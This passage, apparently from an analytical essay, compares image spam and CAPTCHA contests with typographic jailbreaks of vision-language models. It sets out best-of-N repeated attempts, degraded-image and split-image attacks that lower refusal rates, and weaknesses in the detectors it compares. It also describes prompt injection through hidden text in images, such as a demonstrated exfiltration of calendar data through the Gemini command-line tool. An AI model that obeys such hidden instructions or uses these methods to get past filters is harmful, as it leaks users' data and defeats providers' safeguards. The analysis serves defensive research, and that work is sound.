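Spammers gave up on images when too few of their messages reached inboxes. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the 25 million clear pictures in the earlier hypothetical campaign. Then 250,000 get through, and 25,000 of the recipients read them. At one cent per reader, the spammer earns $250 from a campaign that cost $500.

A jailbreaker who faces an equally good filter is in a much better position. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

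1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.01 and N = 100, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A 99% failure rate would ruin the spammer, but the jailbreaker loses only some time and usage fees. At one cent per try, 100 tries cost a dollar. Making the pictures is quick, since Gong and colleagues' script produced 50 in 1.2 seconds. A filter that stops 99.9% of tries lets through a tenth as many, but the jailbreaker can restore the 63% chance by trying 1,000 times.

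In the CAPTCHA scheme of von Ahn and colleagues, the website could require several passes in a row, so repetition made an attacker less likely to get through. Repetition helps a jailbreaker, who needs only one success. If each try has a 10% chance of working, two independent tries have a 19% chance of producing at least one success.

Repeated tries can work even without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 as ordinary typed text. When they sent each request once, the model gave no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and a rough check by hand found one for about 42%.

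Those figures depend heavily on the judge. A simpler check that counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 100%, though some of those replies were incoherent. With more tries, the measured rate can rise either because the model fails or because the judge counts nonsense as help. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current models.

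The 63% figure also depends on every request having the same chance of success. If half of them succeeded 2% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 1%, but 100 tries at each would get answers to only 43% of the requests. More tries could never raise this above 50%.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of variation in data from 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially as the number of tries grows. Averaged over all the requests, that chance usually shrinks much more slowly, because some requests almost never succeed and make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

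Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to estimate what a more persistent attacker could achieve. If u(n) is the share of requests that remain unanswered after n tries, their estimate for a larger number of tries N is

u(N) ≈ u(n) × (n/N)^α.

The exponent α is small when many requests have a very low chance of success. If α is 0.4 and 40% of requests remain unanswered after 100 tries, about 16% will remain unanswered after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law, so estimates far beyond the tested number of tries are less certain.

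A test that allows only one try per request can even rank attacks in the wrong order. In one of Feng and colleagues' comparisons, the attack that succeeded less often on the first try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### When another try is not a new chance

If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same picture, sending 100 identical copies is no more likely to succeed than sending one. The sender can get a different verdict only by changing something in the picture that the filter measures. Near-duplicate filters limited spammers in a similar way, because they could block thousands of slightly different copies after identifying one.

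A model that judges requests as it answers them is less consistent. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the model can refuse a request one time and answer it the next, and each new reply is another chance for a mistake.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements using typed requests. On one open model, a defence that combined judging and answering stopped 99.8% of individual tries but failed on 12 of 100 requests when the researchers tried each one 100 times. A separate classifier stopped fewer individual tries, 95.6%, but failed on only 10 requests.

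If every try had been independent and every request equally difficult, those rates would have produced about 18 and 99 failures. So the classifier's mistakes must have been concentrated on a few requests, which it got wrong repeatedly. The researchers recommend a separate check that doesn't vary at random, but they didn't measure how many harmless requests it would block.

An attacker can also learn from each refusal and make the next try more likely to succeed, in which case the formula for independent tries understates the risk. In 2006, spammers could test their emails on a private copy of SpamAssassin, but someone attacking a commercial AI model normally has to send the tests to the company that runs it, which gives the company a chance to notice.

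The company can then close the account. If it does so at the fifth blocked picture, and its filter stops 99% of tries, the attacker has a 4.9% chance of succeeding before losing the account (1 − 0.99⁵) and would need about 20 accounts for each answer. The price of an account now matters much more than the price of a picture. Opening accounts in bulk is an older problem, and websites adopted CAPTCHAs partly to stop it.

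Closing accounts too readily would harm innocent users. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless pictures, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance that at least one is blocked, but only about a 0.4% chance that five or more are. A provider can therefore limit repeated tries without shutting out many ordinary users, if false positives are independent. A doctor or content moderator who regularly sends the kind of picture that confuses the filter would reach five blocked pictures much sooner.

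None of this protects an open model that someone runs on their own computer. There is no account to close, and the user can remove any separate filter.

### Better reading helps both sides

People's ability to read image spam stayed about the same from 2003 to 2008, so filters only had to learn to read it as well as people could. In a typographic jailbreak, the intended reader is a machine, like the filter, and developers keep improving its ability to read.

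A formula from Zhou and colleagues helps to separate the effects. They write the success rate of an attack as

A = I × (1 − r) × q.

Here, I is the chance that the model grasps the harmful request, r is the chance that it refuses a request it has grasped, and q is the chance that its answer is useful if it doesn't refuse. Suppose a model grasps half of the requests in a set of hard-to-read pictures, refuses 80% of those, and gives useful answers to 90% of the rest of those it grasps. The attack succeeds 9% of the time. If the model learns to read every picture but still refuses 80% of the requests, the success rate doubles to 18%. The developer then has to raise the refusal rate to 90% to bring the success rate back to 9%.

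Tests with different text sizes show that a model's ability to read the text can limit an attack. With the smallest text, Balakrishnan and colleagues found success rates of 1.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% on Mistral Large 3. With somewhat larger text, the rates rose to 21.6% and 73.5%. Increasing the size further made little difference, presumably because the models could already read the words.

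Better reading has probably already had most of its effect on attacks that use clear text. A leading model can already read an ordinary screenshot, so I is close to 1 and an attack's success rate depends mainly on whether the model refuses. Further progress in OCR won't make these attacks fade unless models' judgement improves too.

The outcome could be different for text that machines still find hard to read. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) found that vision-language models read only one of two layers of text when people can read both. This weakness currently offers some accidental protection, because a jailbreaker can't use a request that the model can't read. If a developer improves the model's reading before updating the filter, the model could start to read requests that the filter misses.

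The claim that machine reading improves is therefore well supported, but this doesn't mean the reading gap will close for good. With a separate filter, the outcome depends on whether the filter keeps up with the model. If the model judges the content itself, there may be no gap to close.

### A game between the sender and the filter

The argument from precedent also barely covers how each side responds to the other. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the sender is penalised for every change to a message and the filter is designed for the changes the sender is expected to make.

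The filter in their model adds up evidence from the words in an email, much like Graham's. The sender knows how the filter works and looks for the cheapest set of changes that will get the email through. If V is the value of getting it through and W is the total cost of the changes, the sender makes them only when

W < V.

Suppose a spam email scores 4 points above the filter's threshold, and each harmless word such as "tonight" lowers the score by 1 point. The spammer adds just enough words to get through, because adding more would take extra effort and bring no benefit.

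This thrift gives the filter something to look for. When an email x′ falls just below the threshold, the filter works out which spam emails the sender might have changed into it:

P(x′ after changes | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every spam email x that the sender would turn into x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the sender would have sent it unchanged. An email that contains a sales pitch and exactly enough harmless words to pass may be rare in legitimate mail but common among disguised spam, so the filter can block it even though its ordinary score is acceptable.

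Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails. In their scoring, the sender lost 1 unit for each change and gained 20 for getting an email through. They counted blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad for the filter as missing a spam email.

| Sender's changes | Filter | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
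| None | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Adds harmless words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Adds harmless words | Anticipates changes | 93 | 0 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | Anticipates changes | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam completely defeated the ordinary filter, while the filter that anticipated this did as well as if the spammer had changed nothing. When the researchers treated blocking a legitimate message as 1,000 times as bad as missing a spam email, the anticipating filter still blocked no legitimate messages but missed 164 spam emails with added words.

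The sender can respond to the new filter. In a simplified version with repeated rounds, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Once spammers had used certain harmless words for a while, the filter began to treat them as suspicious. The spammers switched to other words, the filter went back to treating the old ones as harmless, and the cycle repeated.

Several assumptions of the game don't carry over well to jailbreaks:

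- **Costs of changes.** An altered spam email still has to sell something, whereas a jailbreaker only needs the model to understand the request. The picture can be ugly or suspicious, and almost any change is cheap.
- **Knowledge.** The game assumes that both sides know how the filter works and what each outcome is worth to the other. This was fairly realistic for SpamAssassin's rules, and it is for an open AI model. A commercial provider can hide its filter, but it can't tell whether an answer is worth nothing to a bored user or thousands of dollars to a fraudster.
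- **Value of each success.** Every delivered spam email is worth another 20 units in the experiment. One useful answer may give a jailbreaker everything they wanted, so the average number of blocked tries is a poor measure of the harm.
- **Cost of errors.** A blocked email may vanish without the recipient knowing, which is why Dalvi and colleagues gave false positives such a high penalty. A chatbot user can see the refusal and rephrase the request. For the most dangerous subjects, a missed request may be far worse than a wrongly refused one, so the provider can justify a much stricter threshold.

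The idea of anticipating an attacker's changes carries over. A developer can work out which changes a jailbreaker would find easy, including moving words from typed text into a picture, and train the model or filter to handle them. Calculating the easiest change in advance is harder with a modern model, because it doesn't simply add up scores for separate words.

### Reacting and anticipating

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use spam to explain the difference between reactive and proactive defence. In a reactive contest, the attacker studies the current defence and finds a way around it, and then the designer studies the new attack and responds. Their example is image spam, where spammers found new tricks to get past each new filter and designers built new filters in response.

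A proactive designer tries to go through this cycle before releasing the system. The designer sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to change, simulates the attacks, and fixes the weaknesses that matter. Biggio and Roli also recommend testing with increasingly strong attacks, because the filter that is most accurate on ordinary data may be the first to fail as attacks get stronger. For a jailbreak, one measure of strength is the number of tries.

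Reactive defence suited image spam fairly well. Each message did little harm, and a campaign had to send millions of similar ones, so a filter that learned from the first few thousand could stop most of the damage. *Wild Patterns* warns that this approach can't prevent previously unseen attacks. But *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) notes in a footnote that, in some abstract models, a defence that keeps learning from its losses can compete with a proactive one.

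Being able to fix weaknesses quickly is most reassuring when each successful attack does little harm. If a jailbreak gives someone usable help with a serious crime, a fix the next day doesn't take the answer back. The fix does protect against the next person who tries the same method, and others are likely to try it because people share jailbreaks and researchers publish them. Developers still benefit from reacting quickly, but they have more reason than spam filter developers did to find weaknesses before release.

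## What the precedents predict, checked against the evidence

The contests over image spam and CAPTCHAs suggest some narrow predictions about how attackers and defenders will behave, and most of these can now be compared with results from AI models. The history of image spam doesn't guarantee that typographic jailbreaks will fade.

### A separate reader will be evaded

Spammers cut up their images to get past filters. In tests by Gong and colleagues, the same trick raised FigStep's success rate from 34% to 70% on GPT-4V and from 48% to 62% on GPT-4o.

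Attackers can still evade a filter that reads text less accurately than the model it protects. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, rendered harmful requests as text in low-resolution images. The free OCR program PaddleOCR read 68% of the characters correctly, while ten AI models read between 78% and 98%, each at the resolution where it was easiest to attack. A filter that used PaddleOCR would often judge a garbled version of a request that the model could read well. The researchers didn't test such a filter in front of a model, so we don't know how many attacks would have got through.

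Attackers can also switch methods when one kind of picture stops working. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried several published attacks with 313 harmful requests. With one try per request, FigStep pictures never succeeded on GPT-4o and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The earlier 48% success rate on GPT-4o came from different questions, repeated tries and human judges, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the original attack had lost most of its effectiveness on that model.

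Another attack transformed the words in the picture and told the model how to recover them. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-4o and at most 2% of the time on Claude. The results don't show whether a separate filter or the model's own training caused the difference.

The prediction therefore held for the early commercial models. It probably still holds wherever a provider relies on simple OCR, but outsiders can rarely check because providers don't reveal how their filters work.

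### Obfuscation becomes evidence

When spammers damaged the text in their images to defeat OCR, Biggio and colleagues' filter could treat the damage as a sign of spam. An AI provider could likewise flag unusual-looking pictures, but this works only if attack pictures look different from the screenshots, scans and photographed documents that people send every day.

Chen and colleagues tested a simple version of this defence. One of their attacks combines twelve tiles into one picture, with parts of the request in three tiles and distracting images in the other nine. They compared the compressed file sizes of these tiles with those of web images of the same dimensions, including photographs, fliers and party invitations. Cluttered pictures usually produce larger compressed files.

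The filter's AUC is the chance that it rates a random attack tile as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Using file size, the filter had an AUC of 0.63. When set to catch 80% of the attack tiles, it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

A measure of how varied the pixels were had an even lower AUC, 0.42, because the tiles with text were plainer than most photographs. Combining both measures raised the AUC to 0.68, but a filter set to catch 80% of attacks also flagged 76% of harmless tiles.

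If whole pictures behaved like these tiles and one in 1,000 was an attack, the file-size filter would catch 800 of the 1,000 attacks in a million pictures. It would also flag about 669,000 harmless pictures, so only about one flag in 840 would be correct.

More sophisticated detectors can also respond to how a picture looks rather than what it means. In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how well four detectors separated FigStep pictures with varied fonts, sizes and colours from ordinary harmless pictures, and then from harmless questions drawn as text in the same style. The table shows each detector's AUC.

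| Detector | Compared with ordinary harmless pictures | Compared with harmless text in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, 7B | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| HiddenDetect, 13B | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| JailDAM | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| SelfGuard | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The first three detectors seem to have responded mostly to whether an image contained text. The smaller version of HiddenDetect usually rated the harmless text as more suspicious than the harmful text. Any of these detectors would wrongly flag many harmless screenshots.

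SelfGuard, the researchers' own detector, did far better, although its near-perfect score may be partly due to the test's design. The harmless pictures contained questions and came with a typed instruction to answer them, whereas FigStep's pictures contained unfinished texts. A detector could use this difference to separate the two groups without judging whether the content was harmful.

SelfGuard also wrongly flagged harmless requests more often when they had an unusual form, such as a long question or one that required several steps of reasoning. It flagged 20% of these while catching 99% of the attacks. The older detectors flagged 27% to 40%.

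Some developers may make degraded text more common. Song and colleagues studied a technique that turns long documents into compact pictures so that a model can process them with less computation. If the technique becomes popular, a filter that treats small or blurry text as suspicious will flag a lot of routine work.

One result from a commercial service does look like a filter reacting to strange pictures. When Chen and colleagues filled the distracting tiles with random noise, all 313 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 came back empty or with an error. The rate was 4% when the tiles were photographs and 42% when they were generated scenes related to the request. The reason isn't clear from the logs. The test also didn't measure how often the service would block harmless pictures that contained noise.

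The evidence so far therefore refutes the prediction as a rule about appearance alone. The rule worked better for spam because spammers had to damage their text to get past OCR, whereas FigStep's text is clean and looks like an ordinary screenshot. Unusual features may still help as part of a larger score, as they did in spam filtering, but Jing and colleagues did not test SelfGuard against attackers who fully adapt to it.

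### Better reading leaves errors of judgement

Fumera and colleagues found that their spam filter missed almost as much spam when they transcribed the text in images by hand as when they used OCR, so reading the text perfectly barely helped. A filter that reads text in images as well as an AI model does should likewise still misjudge whether some requests are harmful.

Song and colleagues' main experiment supports this. They framed 770 harmful requests as role play and drew them as pictures at nine resolutions. Three AI judges assessed the answers, and a human expert decided when they disagreed. The table gives the success rates for two of the models.

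| Model | Typed | Clear picture | Degraded picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.3% | 5.2% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% |

At the lowest resolutions, the attack failed because the models couldn't read the text. At somewhat higher resolutions, they could read most of it but refused much less often than they did with clear pictures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the typed requests but 43% of those shown in degraded images. These figures make the attack look slightly more effective than it was, because each model's figure comes from the worst of its nine resolutions.

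This helps explain why other studies found images of text less dangerous than typed text. The models in Wang and colleagues' MMJailBench tests could read nearly all of the instructions shown as images, while the heavy blur in Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests probably made the words illegible. Text in images seems most dangerous when it is hard to read but still legible.

Song and colleagues suggest that deciphering the text interferes with the model's safety check, an effect they call "cognitive overload". They trained simple classifiers to detect harmful typed requests from a model's internal activity. With clear pictures, the classifiers detected harm in the model's early layers, but with degraded pictures they did so only in later layers. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the delay causes the failure. A shortage of image data doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding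 blank space until the degraded pictures were as large as the clear ones left Qwen's success rate at 69%.

The researchers then told the models to transcribe the text, judge whether it was harmful, and only then respond. On Qwen, the attack's success rate fell from 67% to 4%. The same model did both the reading and the judging, so its judgement improved without outside help with reading.

On 300 harmless document tasks, the three tested models never wrongly refused, and their answers became more accurate. With only 300 tasks, the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 1%, and ordinary documents are easier to judge than borderline requests. The extra steps also roughly doubled the length of the output, which makes the method slower and more expensive.

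#### Classifiers that judge text and images together

A provider can also use a separate classifier that considers the picture and the typed text together. SelfGuard is one example. Its developers trained it without real attacks by altering harmless pairs of images and text in three ways: they mismatched the text and picture, added harmful concepts, or added manipulative instructions. The detector learned a score for each kind of change and combines them:

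E = αM + βF + γT.

Here M measures the mismatch between picture and text, F measures manipulative formatting, and T measures harmful content. The detector learns the weights α, β and γ during training and flags a request if E exceeds a threshold. SpamAssassin adds up points in much the same way.

The results depend heavily on the threshold, as the table shows for four settings. I calculated the false positive rates from the published precision figures, assuming 218 harmless inputs, the number used in several of the researchers' other tests.

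| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 14% |
| 0.45 | 92% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 1% |

To bring false positives down to 1%, the provider would have to let through nearly a third of the attacks.

The results also depend heavily on the choice of harmless inputs. SelfGuard, placed in front of Qwen3-VL-8B, stopped all the FigStep attacks and flagged none of the ordinary harmless inputs. But in another test, it flagged 18% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, and JailDAM flagged 82% of them.

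Classifiers have particular trouble when the meaning depends on the picture and text together. SelfGuard's AUC fell to 0.85 on a set of requests whose parts were harmless separately but unsafe together. The other detectors scored between 0.40 and 0.66.

Classifiers also often flag harmless content. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports a test of six classifiers on 428 harmless pairs, including fictional scenarios, in which the picture or the text might look unsafe by itself. The best classifier, PerceptGuard, wrongly flagged 42.5% of the pairs, while Nemotron-Guard-3.5 flagged 78.3%. These pairs were chosen for their difficulty, so the rates in everyday use should be much lower.

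#### Safety training with images

Developers can also train the model itself on harmful pictures. The VLGuard project did this with versions of LLaVA, using pictures with safety labels. In Jing and colleagues' test, which included unusual harmless requests, two of the resulting models caught 98% of attacks but also flagged about 40% of the harmless requests.

Still, judgement can differ greatly between models that read about equally well. In MMJailBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful help 59% of the time, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B 20%, and the commercial Qwen3-VL-Plus 62%. The models rarely misunderstood a request, so reading errors can't account for most of these differences. The study doesn't show how much of Qwen3-VL-8B's improvement over the older model came from safety training with images.

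The evidence therefore bears out the third prediction. Reading text in images more accurately closes one route past the gatekeeper, but even classifiers that examine the whole request make many errors, and models that read equally well can differ widely in what they refuse.

### Defence moves from content to behaviour and source

Spam filters began to check who sent a message, and CAPTCHA providers began to score visitors' behaviour and connections. If AI providers follow the same path, they will rely less on judging each picture and more on monitoring accounts and limiting what their systems can do.

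Published success rates reveal little about the effect of account monitoring because they usually count successful answers per request. Chen and colleagues sent each commercial model 313 requests under each of five attack configurations, or 1,565 requests per model. An ordinary user who tried that might lose their account long before finishing, but the success rate would not reflect this.

Research on CAPTCHAs has the same limitation. COGNITION, by Wang and colleagues, checked models' answers against an offline collection of puzzles, without contacting a live verification service. The results show which puzzles the models can solve, but not whether a website would have blocked the models for suspicious behaviour.

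Account monitoring also depends on the filter's accuracy. SelfGuard flagged 20% of the unusual requests. If a provider closed accounts at the fifth flagged picture, an honest user who made similar requests would lose the account after 25 pictures on average. A provider would have to combine the flags with other evidence, or have a person review them, before punishing anyone.

Limits on an agent's actions address a different threat, prompt injection. The provider or user can require the agent to ask for approval before it sends data or makes a purchase. The chance of harm is then

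h = f × a,

where f is the chance that the agent follows the planted instruction and a is the chance that the resulting action goes ahead.

Suppose the agent follows 5% of such instructions. If every action goes ahead automatically, the chance of harm is also 5%. If the agent has to ask and the user approves 10% of the harmful actions, the chance falls to 0.5%. But if constant requests for approval make the user careless enough to approve 60%, the chance rises to 3%.

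In an August 2025 demonstration, the security company Trail of Bits used an image with hidden instructions to make Google's Gemini command-line tool send a user's calendar data to an outside email address. The attack relied on a setting that approved the tool's actions automatically. If the tool had asked for approval first, the user would have had a chance to stop it.

Permissions do much less against typographic jailbreaks, because the user wants the forbidden answer and would approve the permission request. The answer may also be harmful even if the model takes no other action.

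The prediction has not been tested for account monitoring. For agents, the demonstration supports limiting permissions, but one case is too little evidence to tell how much harm such limits would prevent in everyday use.

### The gap can reverse

In the Trail of Bits attack, the user could not see the instructions because they appeared only after the software had shrunk the picture for the model. Neither precedent would lead us to expect this, because both relied on text that people could read, while text meant to control an AI agent only has to be readable by the machine.

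Laboratory tests had already suggested that this was possible. Besides testing the faint lettering described earlier, Gong and colleagues replaced the visible text with computed noise. A person looking at the noise would have had little idea what the attacker was asking for. On MiniGPT-4, the noise succeeded on 80% of questions about illegal activity, 38% about hate speech and 80% about malicious software, compared with 82%, 38% and 86% for pictures with visible text.

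Hiding text from people has limited use in a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker and already knows what the text says. Hiding it might still get it past a human moderator or a weak OCR filter. It is much more useful in prompt injection, where the user might otherwise notice the instructions.

AI browsers have had this problem too. In October 2025, the browser company Brave reported that it had hidden instructions in a web page as text too faint for people to see easily. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked Perplexity's Comet browser about it, the assistant could treat the hidden text as commands. Brave's browser competes with Comet, so the company had an interest in publicising the flaw.

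Changes that people would not notice can also make a safety filter reject its users' harmless pictures. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures this way, and safety classifiers rejected them in up to 84% of cases.

These demonstrations support the prediction, although they don't show how often criminals use such methods. The reversal also removes a limit that helped spam filters, because an attacker who writes only for a machine loses nothing by making the text invisible to people.
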